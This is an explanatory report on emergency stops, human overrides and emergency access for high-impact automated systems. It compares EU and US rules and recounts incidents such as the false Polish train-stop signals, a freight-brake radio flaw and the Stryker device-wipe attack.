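# Emergency stops and human overrides for high-impact automated systems, and how to keep them from being used to destroy or expose data

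## What an emergency stop is and why it needs protection

An emergency stop is a control that quickly brings a system to a safe state, whatever the system is doing. Most people know it as the red mushroom-shaped button on a factory machine. *Safety of machinery* (2015), the International Organization for Standardization's standard for machinery stops, defines it as a stop that a person triggers with a single action to avert or reduce danger to people, the machine or the work in progress. The standard also requires that it work at all times and take precedence over all the machine's other functions.

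In 2026 American legislators proposed emergency stops for artificial intelligence, under the name "kill switch". *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji) uses the term for any means of rapidly shutting down processes that seem to be contributing to a harmful event. Software rarely has a single stop button. An operator can block one network address or many, or disconnect one chip or a whole data centre, and the company with technical control over each of these points may not be the one that built the AI. *What even is an AI kill switch?* (Hall) quotes Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the RAND Corporation, as saying that stopping a model at a single site can be as simple as unplugging a cable, while stopping it worldwide would be almost impossible.

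A stop control needs protection because anyone who can halt a service can deny it to everyone who depends on it. If the same login also allows deleting files or opening records, someone who steals it can do those things too.

A hypothetical hospital has 40 delivery robots that carry medicines from the pharmacy to the wards. Each robot records video as it moves through the corridors and stores the names of the patients whose medicines are in its drawers. A central AI scheduler, running on the hospital's own servers, decides where each robot goes and in what order. Anyone standing next to a robot can press a red button on its body to stop it, and a supervisor in the control room can send a stop command to one robot or to all 40.

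### Five powers that people confuse

Suppose a patient falls in a hospital corridor as a robot rolls towards her. A nurse presses the red button, and the robot brakes to a halt. This emergency stop changes nothing in the robot's memory. Under the ISO standard, the robot must stay stopped until somebody resets it by hand, and the reset must not start it moving again. Restarting it takes a separate action, which the hospital may want a different person to perform.

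An override is a human action that replaces or cancels a decision of the automated system, with or without stopping it. For example, if the scheduler sends out routine tablets ahead of an antibiotic that a very sick patient needs now, a pharmacist can put the antibiotic first while all 40 robots keep moving. The European Union's AI Act lists overrides and stops separately. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the people who oversee a high-risk system must be able to disregard or reverse its output, and a separate item requires that they be able to halt it in a safe state with a "stop" button or similar procedure. The pharmacist needs medical knowledge to override the scheduler well, but a visitor needs none to stop a robot that is about to hit a child.

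Shutdown means taking a system out of service, usually in a planned order and without hurry. For example, on a Sunday night the hospital's technicians let the robots finish their rounds, send them to their chargers and switch off the scheduler to install new software. "Emergency shutdown" is closer in meaning to "emergency stop". In its 2023 guide to the security of industrial control systems, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) uses the term for a type of safety system that brings a dangerous process to a safe state.

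Erasure destroys data, as when a technician wipes the video and patients' names from an old robot before the hospital sells it. The wipe makes nobody physically safer, because the robot is already standing still with its battery out. If its motors had power, the robot could still run someone over after its memory was wiped.

Emergency access, which many hospitals call "break glass", is a procedure that grants normally forbidden access in a crisis and logs it. Suppose a patient reacts badly to a drug at night. The duty doctor isn't normally allowed to read the robots' delivery records, so she invokes the procedure, gives a reason, and finds out which medicine arrived and when. The system records her name and the time. She hasn't stopped the robots or changed anything, but she has seen other patients' names.

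A cleaner should be able to press the red emergency stop button, but doesn't need to be able to reverse the scheduler, wipe a robot or read a delivery record. If one login controls all of these functions, the cleaner must be given either access to all of them or no access, even to the stop.

### The safe state

The safe state is the condition, chosen in advance, in which a stopped system does the least harm. It often requires leaving some equipment on. ISO gives the example of magnetic chucks, which hold a workpiece in place on some machines. They may have to stay powered during an emergency stop, because releasing a spinning workpiece creates a new danger. Brakes may need power for the same reason. The stop also must not interfere with other protection, such as fire suppression or the release of a trapped person.

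Designers have to choose the safe state in advance because ISO requires that people be able to press the button without first thinking through the effects. A nurse stopping a robot in a corridor cannot work out whether it will block a fire door, or whether its locked drawer holds something a patient needs within minutes. Some machines have no safe state that pressing a button can bring about, and the standard exempts machines where an emergency stop would not reduce the risk.

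The safe state is harder to choose for software, partly because a stop can affect much more than the part that went wrong. Feldgoise and colleagues point out that broader interventions may cause more collateral damage. In the hospital, cutting power to the server room would stop the scheduler and every other program on those servers.

### Two demands on every stop

An emergency stop must work every time an authorised person uses it, and for nobody else. A failure on demand occurs if, for example, a nurse presses the button and the robot keeps moving. A spurious stop occurs if a damaged cable halts the robots when nobody needs them to stop. An unauthorised stop occurs if a dismissed employee sends the stop command from home.

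Protective relays cut off a section of the power grid when something goes wrong in it, and electrical engineers have long struggled to set their sensitivity. *Dependability Versus Security* (Pond, Lu and Mack, 2009) calls this an "age-old battle". If relays are too sensitive, they cut off parts of the grid more often than necessary, which causes outages and can threaten the stability of the whole system, but if they aren't sensitive enough, they miss real faults. "Security" in the paper's title means avoiding needless action, not protection against attackers. Attackers make the problem worse because faults occur at random, while an attacker can wait for the moment when a stop does the most damage.

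Requiring a password for an emergency stop slows down attackers, but also operators responding to an emergency. NIST warns that the time an operator needs to enter credentials at a control screen may delay the response, with consequences for safety, health or the environment. If a robot moves at one metre a second and the supervisor takes ten seconds to log in, the robot travels ten metres before the supervisor can send the stop command.

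People also bypass controls that get in the way of their work. Pen Test Partners' *Got the security controls wrong in OT and maritime* describes control screens that lock after two and a half minutes without activity. An operator starts a pump, walks over to check the plant, and comes back to stop the pump but meets a password prompt. Engineers then devise a workaround, so the lock has delayed the rightful user without keeping anyone out. The firm has seen doors wedged open and locks disabled elsewhere for similar reasons. Infosecurity Magazine's *Energy Operations* reports that some energy companies instead often keep default passwords so that operators can act quickly in a physical emergency, which gives the same quick access to any intruder who knows the default.

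Requiring a second person's agreement has the same double effect, and invented figures can show its rough size. In this example, the hospital names two supervisors. Each answers in time in 90 per cent of emergencies, an attacker has a 1 per cent chance of stealing each supervisor's credentials, and all these events are independent.

| Rule | Stop goes out in an emergency | Attacker can send a stop |
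|---|---|---|
| Either supervisor is enough | 1 − 0.1² = 99% | 1 − 0.99² ≈ 2% |
| Both must agree | 0.9² = 81% | 0.01² = 0.01% |

The second rule cuts the attacker's chances about 200-fold, but it also raises the chance that a command fails when needed from 1 per cent to 19 per cent. No hospital would accept that failure rate for stopping a robot that is moving toward a patient. The rule seems sensible, though, for a command that erases every patient's name, where a day's delay would do little harm.

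Facebook ran into this conflict on 4 October 2021, when a routine maintenance command accidentally took down every connection in the network that links its data centres (Facebook, 2021). An audit tool should have blocked the command, but it had a bug. Engineers could not get in remotely, so the company sent people to the buildings, where strong physical security and tamper-resistant equipment slowed them down. Facebook concluded that better everyday security was worth a slower recovery from a rare event.

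NIST is stricter about industrial systems, where it considers any security measure that impairs safety unacceptable. The two positions are compatible because Facebook was weighing a longer outage, with nobody standing in front of a moving machine. In the hospital, NIST's rule fits the red button, and Facebook's reasoning fits the servers that hold the records.

Some measures ease the conflict by checking identity before an emergency begins. When a login would endanger safety or performance, NIST suggests substitutes such as card-controlled entry to the control room. The supervisor proves who she is at the door and can then stop the robots without typing anything, but the hospital has to trust everyone in the room.

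### Three separate harms

NIST's list of the possible results of a cyber incident includes disclosure, disruption and destruction as separate items. For a stop control, these correspond to unauthorised disclosure, loss of service and unauthorised destruction, and each can happen without the others.

Facebook's users experienced a loss of service. The company mentions no erased or leaked data in its account, and the services came back after engineers restored the connections, though they had to increase the load gradually because a sudden surge could have caused new crashes. An intruder who halts all 40 robots in the hospital causes the same kind of harm. Everyone notices within minutes, and porters can carry the medicines by hand, but a patient can still die because a dose arrives late.

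Unauthorised disclosure may happen without disrupting the service. An intruder could copy a month of corridor video and a list of patients' names while the hospital's robots continue their rounds, and perhaps nobody would notice. Restarting the system or restoring a backup would not undo the disclosure, because the intruder would already have the data.

The harm from unauthorised destruction depends on whether another copy of the data exists. If someone wipes the delivery log, the robots may keep running, but doctors can no longer use it to check which patient received which drug. A sound backup repairs most of the damage.

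Protecting data against one harm can increase the risk of another. Every backup that guards against destruction is one more copy to steal. Encryption guards against disclosure, but if the hospital loses the key, the data is in effect destroyed. A robot that wipes its memory whenever someone presses the red button would leave nothing for a thief to read, but it would also lose its records when the stop was a false alarm.

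### What "high-impact" means

A delivery robot needs more of this care than a coffee machine does, and a US government definition helps to separate such cases. In April 2025 the White House budget office issued memorandum M-25-21 on federal agencies' use of AI. It describes "high-impact AI" as a single category for uses that need extra care because they could affect people's rights or safety (White House, 2025).

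As defined by Vought (2025), in *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*, AI is high-impact when its output is "a principal basis" for decisions or actions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on any of six interests:

- civil rights, civil liberties or privacy
- access to programmes such as education, housing, credit and employment
- access to critical government services or resources
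- human health and safety
- critical infrastructure or public safety
- strategic assets, including valuable property and sensitive or classified information

The memorandum also lists 15 categories of use that agencies must presume to be high-impact. One covers traffic control, fire safety systems in buildings, and the safety-critical functions of infrastructure. Another covers the physical movement of robots, vehicles and industrial equipment that could seriously injure people. A third includes diagnosis, treatment, and the medical functions of medical devices. An agency can rebut the presumption, but an official must give the agency's chief AI officer the reasons in writing. If a use remains high-impact, the agency has further duties, including providing an appropriate fail-safe where practicable.

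Having a human in the loop does not by itself stop a system from being high-impact. *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process* (Kupor, 2026) applies the definition to recruitment by asking what actually justifies a decision. If officials approve the AI's output without examining the underlying record, the AI is still a principal basis for the decision. By the same reasoning, the scheduler is still high-impact if a pharmacist clicks "approve" on every delivery list without reading it.

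The invented hospital's robots fit the category for moving machines if they are heavy or fast enough to cause serious injury, and the scheduler affects health whenever it decides whose medicine comes first. The memorandum may still not apply, because it governs only federal agencies' own use of AI. It could bind a government-run veterans' hospital but not a private one. It also leaves out AI in national security systems, and its definition of AI excludes software that follows only rules written by people. A patient in the corridor faces the same danger in all these cases, so this report uses "high-impact system" more broadly to mean any automated system whose output or movement can significantly affect safety, rights or essential services, whoever owns it and however it works.

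## What current rules require of a stop control

The European Union's AI Act, its Machinery Regulation and the White House memorandum on federal agencies' AI differ on whether a stop control is required, whether anyone must protect it against misuse, and what records to keep. As of December 2026, only the memorandum's duties apply.

### The EU AI Act

The stop duty is in Article 14 of the AI Act, on human oversight, and covers only high-risk systems. A system can be high-risk because of its use, such as remote biometric identification (recognising people at a distance by their faces or other bodily features), or because it is a regulated product or a safety component of one.

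Under the European Commission's text, the provider, the company that puts the system on the market, must supply it in a form that lets its overseers intervene in its operation or interrupt it with a stop button "or a similar procedure". The deployer, the organisation that uses the system, then appoints the overseers. If the hospital's scheduler counted as high-risk, the company that sold it would be the provider and the hospital would be the deployer.

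Under Article 14, overseers need these powers only "as appropriate and proportionate". The provider can build an oversight measure into the system or describe one for the deployer to carry out. The scheduler's supplier might therefore comply by writing a procedure for phoning the server room instead of building a stop button. The article sets no time limit for the stop and doesn't define a safe state.

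Spain's AI supervisory agency reads the duty more strictly. In a non-binding guide, AESIA (2025) advises that every high-risk system needs a mechanism for immediate deactivation, regardless of its autonomy, and that the provider's manuals should describe it. But immediate deactivation does not always bring a system to a halt in a safe state. One of the guide's examples is a smart insulin pump, and a patient still needs insulin after the pump is deactivated.

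Article 14 requires two competent people to separately confirm a remote biometric identification before anyone acts on it, although national or EU law can lift this requirement for police, border and asylum work. This two-person rule does not apply to stopping the system, which one overseer can do alone.

Article 15, on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, is where a designer has to look for protection against misuse. According to the European Commission's *Article 15* page, high-risk systems must resist attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their "use, outputs or performance" by exploiting vulnerabilities. The article doesn't mention the stop control, but it arguably covers an intruder who exploits a software flaw to halt the scheduler, since that alters the scheduler's performance. A dismissed employee with a working login is a harder case, because he is exploiting the hospital's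 failure to cancel his account, which is not necessarily a flaw in the AI system. A current employee who stops the robots out of spite may not be a third party.

The AI-specific attacks listed in Article 15 of the EU AI Act all concern the model and its data, such as corrupting the training data or crafting an input that causes a mistake. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) finds broader legal challenges and shortcomings in these provisions. Article 15 also mentions backup and fail-safe plans, but only as one way to make a system robust, so a provider that achieves robustness by other means doesn't need them.

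Article 12 requires that high-risk systems be able to log events automatically throughout their lifetime, including events that help to identify a risk. An emergency stop would usually qualify, since people press the button because they see a danger. However, the European Commission's *Article 12* page lists minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification systems, whose logs must identify the people who verified a match. The log could therefore show that the scheduler stopped at 14:32 but not who stopped it, which someone investigating an unauthorised stop would want to know first.

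*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* concludes that typical logs are not enough to comply with Article 12 where people and AI share high-risk work. It argues that these logs typically hold inputs, outputs, times, model versions and errors, while many serious failures come from confusion over who does what and how people exercise oversight. This is a demanding reading, because Article 12 doesn't mention roles or delegation. AESIA's simpler recommendation, which would help with overrides, is to record both the action the system proposed or took and the action the responsible person finally carried out.

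The deployer has further duties once a system is in use. According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, the overseers must have the necessary competence, training, authority and support. A supervisor who needs a manager's permission to halt the scheduler arguably lacks that authority. If the hospital has reason to think the scheduler may present a risk even when staff follow the instructions, it must suspend use and inform the supplier and the market surveillance authority without undue delay. This suspension is closer to a shutdown than to an emergency stop, but the hospital still needs a reliable way to carry it out.

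The deployer must keep the logs it controls for at least six months, unless other law, such as data protection law, provides otherwise. That may be too short for an investigation. If someone tampers with the stop in January and the hospital discovers it in August, the relevant log may be gone.

Article 26 requires deletion as well as a stop in one situation. Police who use biometric identification on recorded material to search for a suspect generally need authorisation from a judge or an administrative authority, at the latest within 48 hours. If the authority refuses, they must stop that use immediately and delete the personal data linked to it. The deletion covers only data from the refused search, and the police file must still document the use. The ordinary stop in Article 14 doesn't require deletion, so a provider can't cite it to justify a button that also wipes the memory.

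### When the AI Act's duties begin

These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026 to the listed high-risk uses, and from 2 August 2027 to high-risk AI in regulated products. Less than a week before the first date, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force and postponed both. The technical standards were late, as were the national authorities meant to supervise compliance. Articles 12, 14, 15 and 26 now apply from 2 December 2027 to the listed uses, and from 2 August 2028 to the products.

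Many systems will be exempt for longer, because the Act's high-risk rules will generally apply to a system already on the market before the relevant date only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Selling one unit before that date exempts the whole model. For example, a supplier that lawfully sells a single copy of a listed high-risk system in November 2027 can keep selling that model for years, with or without a stop, as long as the design stays the same. A buyer in 2029 therefore can't assume that a newly delivered system has the stop that Article 14 describes. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 at the latest.

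The Omnibus also changes the definition of a safety component, which determines whether much of the AI in products is high-risk. An AI system has a safety function if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, as with a vision system that stops a robot from hitting a patient. The hospital's scheduler probably doesn't have a safety function, because it is intended to make deliveries efficient, and the European Union expressly excludes systems intended solely for efficiency or convenience. The scheduler could still be a safety component under the other half of the definition, which covers components whose failure endangers health and safety.

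The European Commission may further limit the requirement for a stop control in some products. By 2 August 2027 it must specify where product laws already give equivalent protection, and it can limit the AI Act's requirements there, including Articles 12, 14 and 15, as long as this does not reduce the overall level of protection. A European standard on logging, transparency and human oversight should give more detail on how to comply, but it was still in development when AESIA revised its guide in December 2025.

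### The EU Machinery Regulation

Machinery Regulation 2023/1230 is the more important law for the robots themselves. It applies from 20 January 2027, when it replaces a 2006 directive, according to EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026). The regulation's rules on stopping apply whether or not a machine contains AI.

The Omnibus removed machinery from the AI Act's main high-risk regime, so Article 14 won't apply directly to the AI that keeps a robot from hitting people. Instead, the Commission must write matching requirements into the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. The transfer covers the AI Act's requirements on oversight, logging and cybersecurity, but not Article 26, which requires deployers to suspend a risky system and keep the logs (*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*). EUROGIP cautions that the effect will depend on what the Commission writes.

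The Machinery Regulation requires an emergency stop much more firmly than the AI Act does. According to the text on EUR-Lex, the EU's database of its laws, every machine must have at least one emergency stop device, except portable machines held or guided by hand and machines where the device wouldn't reduce the risk. The device must be clearly visible and quick to reach, and it must stop the dangerous process as fast as possible without creating additional risks. The regulation's rules on constant availability and restarting closely match the ISO standard's, but they will be legally binding on manufacturers.

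Several provisions cover the link between the person giving a stop command and the machine. A loss of power or of the network connection must not prevent the machine from stopping once someone has given the command. A failure of wireless control must not create a hazardous situation, which matters for robots that receive commands over a hospital's wireless network. If machines work together, the stop controls must also be able to halt related equipment that would be dangerous if it kept running.

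The regulation places fewer limits on stopping a machine than on running it. Where a machine has several control positions, using one must lock out the others, except for their stop controls and emergency stops. A manufacturer may restrict certain functions to certain categories of operator. The hospital could therefore limit who drives a robot by hand while letting anyone in the corridor use the emergency stop.

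The regulation also goes further than the AI Act on protection against misuse:

- Control systems must, where appropriate to the risks, withstand reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts by third parties that would lead to a hazardous situation.
- Connecting another device to the machine, directly or remotely, must not lead to a hazardous situation.
- Manufacturers must identify the software and data that are critical for meeting the safety requirements, and protect them adequately against accidental or intentional corruption.
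- Where a hazard is involved, a control must take effect only through a deliberate action. This guards against a stray elbow but not against a saboteur.

All four provisions address danger from the machine. An intruder who makes the robots ignore their stop buttons creates a hazardous situation, which the manufacturer must guard against if it is reasonably foreseeable. If the intruder brings all 40 robots to a gentle halt, that may not be a hazardous situation in this sense, even though patients miss their medicines. The regulation therefore does more to prevent a stop control from failing when someone uses it than to prevent an unauthorised stop.

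These provisions don't protect the patients' names in a robot's memory either, because the robot can stop safely without those names. But when technicians isolate a machine from its power, the regulation allows some circuits to stay connected for purposes such as protecting information, provided that the manufacturer takes special steps to keep operators safe. A designer can therefore keep a robot's memory powered while its motors are disconnected.

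The regulation's record-keeping rules focus on tampering. The machine must collect evidence of any intervention, legitimate or not, in its software or configuration, or in certain hardware that gives access to safety-critical software. The log of interventions and new versions of safety software must remain available for five years after each upload. Machines with self-evolving behaviour and some autonomy must also record data on how their software-based safety systems make decisions, and keep it for one year. Both records serve only to demonstrate compliance when a national authority makes a reasoned request.

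These records should show whether someone changed the code that carries the stop command. They don't have to show who pressed the red button, and a simple electrical switch may not record who used it. If the hospital wants to know, it has to keep its own record, for instance by having staff report each stop.

### The fail-safe duty for US agencies

The White House memorandum (Vought) requires agencies to equip high-impact AI with "an appropriate fail-safe that minimizes the risk of significant harm". The fail-safe need not be a stop that a person can use. For example, a robot that brakes automatically when it loses contact with the scheduler has a fail-safe even if it has no stop button.

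The duty applies only "when practicable and consistent with existing agency practices". The memorandum illustrates the first condition with an AI safety mechanism that must act immediately to prevent harm. Requiring a person to approve each activation would not be practicable, but the agency must still work out suitable oversight and accountability. This example doesn't justify leaving people with no way to stop the system. The second condition may be looser, because an agency that has never used fail-safes could argue that its existing practices don't call for them.

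Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to document that their high-impact AI met the memorandum's minimum practices. If a use doesn't comply, the agency must safely discontinue it. There are several ways around the duty:

- An agency's chief AI officer can waive a requirement after finding in writing that it would increase overall risk or create an unacceptable obstacle to critical operations. The officer must review each waiver every year and report it to the White House budget office within 30 days. The agency must also publish a summary where law and policy allow.
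- Small, short pilot programmes are exempt if the chief AI officer certifies them. Even then, the agency must apply the minimum practices where practicable.
- The intelligence agencies don't have to follow the minimum practices, though the memorandum encourages them to.

The memorandum contains no specific rule on protecting a fail-safe from misuse. Agencies must monitor the security of their AI where feasible, and continue to follow the general federal rules for authorising information systems. A designer would have to look in those general rules for requirements on logins and access.

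The required records mostly concern the decision to use the AI. Before deployment, an agency must complete an impact assessment that includes an independent review and the signature of the person who accepts the risk. It must also ensure proper documentation of the system and its use, but the memorandum doesn't specifically mention a record of each stop. A federal veterans' hospital would therefore have a record of who accepted the risk of running its robots, but might not have one of who stopped them on a particular day.

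### Which rules leave the stop unsecured

The AI Act requires a stop for high-risk systems and the memorandum requires a fail-safe, but neither specifies how to secure these controls. The Machinery Regulation is more specific about tampering that makes a machine dangerous, but it has no express rule against an unauthorised stop that leaves the machine safe. None of the three expressly requires a record of who used the stop.

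| Rule | Must there be a stop? | Must it be protected against misuse? | What must be recorded? | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 12, 14, 15 and 26 | Yes, for high-risk AI, "as appropriate and proportionate"; a procedure may be enough | Only through general cybersecurity duties | Events relevant to risk; deployers keep logs for at least six months | 2 December 2027 for listed uses; 2 August 2028 for products |
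| EU Machinery Regulation | Yes, with two exceptions | Yes, against corruption and foreseeable attacks that create a hazard | Interventions and safety software versions for five years; some safety decision data for one year | 20 January 2027 |
| US memorandum M-25-21 | No, but a fail-safe "when practicable" | No specific rule | Impact assessments, compliance and waivers | Compliance documents due by 3 April 2026 |

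## How stop and override controls have been abused

The kind of stop that these rules don't expressly guard against has already happened. In August 2023 strangers halted trains across Poland. In March 2026 attackers used an American company's own management software to erase tens of thousands of laptops and phones. For years, hospital staff in Norway and Australia have opened patients' records through procedures meant for exceptional cases, though it seems mostly without ill intent.

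### Halting trains

Polish railways use a radio signal called "radio-stop" that makes trains apply their emergency brakes. On the night of 25 August 2023, someone sent it without authority near Szczecin, in north-west Poland. More than 20 trains stopped at about 23:30, and traffic resumed at about 02:00, according to CFTS's *Unauthorized interference in railway operations causing train stoppages increases in Poland*. By the end of the weekend, false signals had stopped or delayed nearly 100 trains in at least four regions, according to Radio Poland's *False emergency signals stop trains across Poland* (2023). The following Tuesday, false signals stopped 25 passenger trains in four regions, according to TVN24's *Another series of train stoppages due to false alarms*.

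The emergency brakes worked as designed, but an unauthorized person triggered them. The harm was delay and alarm. PKP PLK, the state company that runs the network, said passengers on Tuesday's trains were in no danger. According to *Poland investigates further cases of railway disruptions*, it also said that radio-stop was not part of the system that controls rail traffic.

Police arrested two men, aged 24 and 29, in the eastern city of Białystok. Notes from Poland's *Policeman among those arrested over disruption of Poland's train system* (2023) reports that they were accused of sending the signal three times on the Sunday morning, and that one was a serving police officer. Railway staff had reportedly heard the Russian national anthem on their radios that weekend, but a cybersecurity website said a prank was more likely than an attack. In TVN24's *Investigation into series of train stoppages*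 (2023), a senior security official said that another false signal had followed the arrests.

The senders, whom the press called hackers, may not have had to break into anything. Radio Poland reported that a simple walkie-talkie seemed to be enough, which means the trains braked for anyone who sent the right signal. Such openness helps a track worker who sees a broken rail, just as it helps a nurse who needs to stop a hospital robot with its red button. But whoever presses that button has to stand next to the robot, where other people can see them, and stops only that robot. The Polish signal was as easy to use, but it could stop every train in the area, and its sender could stay out of sight.

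Arresting the senders could not fix this weakness, because anyone else with a similar radio could send the same signal. A lasting fix has to let the train check whether a signal comes from an authorised sender. Until then, repeated false alarms may do further harm by leading drivers to doubt real ones.

American freight trains have the same kind of weakness. A device on the last wagon exchanges radio messages with another in the locomotive and can apply the brakes from the rear on command. On 10 July 2025 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) warned that an outsider could also send those commands. CISA's *End-of-Train and Head-of-Train Remote Linking Protocol (Update C)* lists the weakness as CVE-2025-1727. It affects every version of the protocol that the devices use to exchange messages.

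The receiving device checks whether a message has arrived intact, but not who sent it. The sender calculates a number from the message, called a checksum, and attaches it. The receiver repeats the calculation and rejects the message if the two numbers differ. This catches errors from a poor radio signal, but anyone who knows the formula can attach a correct checksum to a forged message. The last digit of a bank card number similarly reveals a typing mistake but doesn't prove that the person typing owns the card.

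According to CISA, a forged command could stop the train suddenly or make its brakes fail. The same missing check allows both, but brake failure is far more dangerous. CISA rates the weakness at 8.1 out of 10 on one version of the standard severity scale and 7.2 on a newer version. An attacker would have to be within radio range and could not exploit it over the internet. The weakness is proven, but CISA knew of no public case of anyone exploiting it, whereas the Polish signals are known to have been abused.

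SecurityWeek's *Train Brakes Can Be Hacked Over Radio* reports that the rail industry had known about the problem for 20 years. Neil Smith, one of the two researchers CISA credits, first reported it to the US government in 2012 and raised it again in 2024, according to *CISA Issues CVE for Freight Train Braking Flaw* on the news aggregator Particle.news. The Association of American Railroads, whose standards committee maintains the protocol, is working on equipment to replace the old devices, with a target of 2027 according to Particle.news.

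One reason for the delay is that no single manufacturer can fix a fault in a shared protocol. If one company's rear device began requiring authentication, another company's locomotive unit might be unable to provide it. Siemens, which makes some of the devices, has no software fix planned and refers railways to CISA's general interim advice, which is to keep control systems off the internet, put them behind firewalls and use secure connections for remote access. These measures are sensible for an office network but do little to stop someone with a radio beside the track.

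### Erasing a company's devices

Stryker, a large medical equipment maker based in Michigan, manages its employees' laptops and phones with Microsoft Intune. Technicians can use Intune to erase a lost or stolen device remotely, so that a thief can't read what is on it. On 11 March 2026, attackers used this erase command against Stryker. According to the email security company Paubox, investigators confirmed that the attackers had taken over an administrator's account, created another with the highest level of rights, and erased about 80,000 devices.

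The erasure took about three hours. SOCRadar, a security firm, cites a press report that it ran from 5:00 to 8:00 UTC, or 1:00 to 4:00 a.m. in Michigan. The attackers erased more than seven devices a second on average. At that rate, if a technician had noticed the first blank screens and taken ten minutes to find the cause, the attackers would have erased over 4,000 more devices.

Estimates of the number of devices affected differ widely. Handala, the group that claimed responsibility, put it above 200,000, but VPN Central's *Stryker confirms destructive cyberattack as Handala-linked incident disrupts global operations* noted that Stryker had not confirmed this. Cybersecurity Dive reported only thousands. The figure of 80,000 comes from trade press reports about the investigation and is the best supported of the three.

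It is also not certain who was behind the attack. Security Risk Advisors' *Stryker Corporation Cyberattack* (2026) describes Handala as an Iran-linked group and a suspected front for state-sponsored hackers, whose stated motive was retaliation for American missile strikes. Bloomberg's *Cyberattack Hits Stryker; Pro-Iran Group Claims Credit* (2026) reported that, on the day of the attack, neither Stryker nor any cybersecurity agency had confirmed an Iranian role.

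Stryker's *Customer Updates* (2026), posted the next day, said the company had no indication of ransomware or malware. Paubox reports that investigators later found a malicious file that had helped the attackers hide their commands but could not spread to other machines. The erasing was an ordinary function of the management tool. Software that looks for hostile programs has little to detect when someone uses a legitimate tool through an account with the proper rights.

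By destroying data, the attack disrupted Stryker's manufacturing, ordering and shipping. Many employees could not work and went home. ThaiCERT's *Stryker Hit by Cyberattack via Microsoft Systems* (2026) reports that customers had to order through sales representatives while the electronic ordering system was down. Cybersecurity Dive reports that Britain's National Health Service mentioned an interim ordering system for some supplies. Handala claimed to have copied 50 terabytes of data before the erasure, but investigators found no sign of this, so disclosure is doubtful.

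Some of the erased phones belonged to employees who had installed a work profile, which connects a private phone to the company's systems. Many of them lost photos and the eSIM details that connect a phone to its mobile network, according to Security Risk Advisors. The profile gave Stryker's administrators control over the employees' private data, and whoever stole an administrator's account gained the same control.

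Stryker's medical products were less affected. The company told customers that its LIFEPAK devices, which include defibrillators for ambulances and hospitals, had their own security protocols and operated independently of its network. If the same tool had been able to erase the defibrillators, the attack could have endangered patients directly.

Stryker had fully restored its operations by 10 April, a month after the attack (Whooley, 2026, *Stryker operations fully restored after cyberattack*). The company later said the attack had materially affected its first-quarter earnings, but that it did not expect a material effect on its full-year forecast. Employees may never recover photos that were stored only on their phones.

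Requiring a second administrator to approve a mass erasure might not have stopped these attackers. They had one stolen account and one they had created, so they might have been able to approve their own request. A limit on how many devices anyone can erase in an hour would apply whoever made the request, as long as an administrator could not simply remove it. The invented hospital faces the same problem if its technicians use one tool to wipe old robots before a sale, because that tool could also wipe all 40 robots during a night shift.

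### Opening records through emergency access

Misuse of emergency access is hard to notice when staff use that access routinely. *A Study of Access Control Requirements for Healthcare Systems* (Røstad and Edsberg, 2006) examined the access logs of a Norwegian hospital. Its record system gave staff access according to their roles, with exceptions for unforeseen cases. Staff used the exceptions so often and so widely that they were no longer exceptional, and the log had too many entries to check for misuse.

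*Artificial Intelligence–Based Framework for Analyzing Health Care Staff Security Practice* (Yeng, Nweke and colleagues, 2021) cites a Norwegian study in which staff had opened about half of 100,000 records by authorising themselves, and about 45 per cent of users had done so. When nearly half of a hospital's users rely on an exception, a supervisor has no reason to question a single use of it.

Norway's Auditor General (Riksrevisjonen) tested four large hospital trusts in April and May 2014. Its report on access to electronic patient records, *Styring og kontroll av tilgang til helseopplysninger i elektroniske pasientjournaler*, describes two kinds of exception. One let staff open the records of patients who had left, had not yet arrived or were in another department. The other, for emergencies, let them open the records of all patients, including those in psychiatric and addiction care.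 Staff had to give a reason for using either, but the ready-made reasons often didn't fit their work, and the systems accepted any word or even a single character instead.

At the University Hospital of North Norway, when one employee used the first kind of exception, the record also became available to other staff for 24 hours. Two other trusts didn't use the emergency procedure at all, but many of their staff could already cross the boundary between physical and psychiatric records with their normal rights or the lesser exception. A count of emergency uses would therefore have been misleading, because it would have made these two trusts look the most careful of the four.

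All four trusts had written procedures for routine log checks, but none systematically checked the logs on its own initiative. The few checks mostly followed requests from patients. Riksrevisjonen concluded that a trust would discover snooping almost by chance. Employees in two trusts had also shared user names and passwords, so a log could point to an innocent colleague. The health minister promised to follow up Riksrevisjonen's recommendations through formal requirements on the regional health authorities in January 2015.

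Australia's experience is easier to measure because a central log records every override. My Health Record is a national online summary of each patient's health information. Patients can lock all or part of it with a code, and health workers can override the lock in an emergency. ANAO, the national audit office, found that monthly use of the override rose from 80 in July 2018 to 205 in March 2019, about 0.1 per cent of all access to the system. The patient had set a lock in only 8.2 per cent of these cases.

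In more than nine cases out of ten, there was no lock to override. The figures show that people were using an emergency control without knowing what it was for. They don't prove widespread harm to privacy, because many of those users may have seen nothing they couldn't have seen through normal access. But the unnecessary uses made it harder to find the few in which someone had overridden a patient's wishes.

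The agency that runs the system asked for a written explanation of each use. Some organisations never answered, and some answers pointed to a possible breach of the law. By the time of the audit, neither the agency nor the organisations had reported any of these cases to the Information Commissioner, the privacy regulator. ANAO recommended a review of the monitoring and reporting, and the agency agreed.

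In 2022 health workers used the override 6,557 times, or about 546 times a month. Use of the whole system may have grown as well, so the increase is not in itself evidence of more misuse. The regulator then surveyed 150 general practices and 150 pharmacies, all of which had used the function that year according to the central log. OAIC's *Handling of personal information* (2024) reports the results:

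- Of the 222 organisations that answered a question about how often they had used it, 65 per cent said they hadn't used it at all, and only 37 gave the right number.
- Only 28 per cent of respondents said they made a record of each use, and less than 13 per cent reviewed their system's access logs.
- Of the 89 organisations with a policy on keeping such records, almost half did not keep them.

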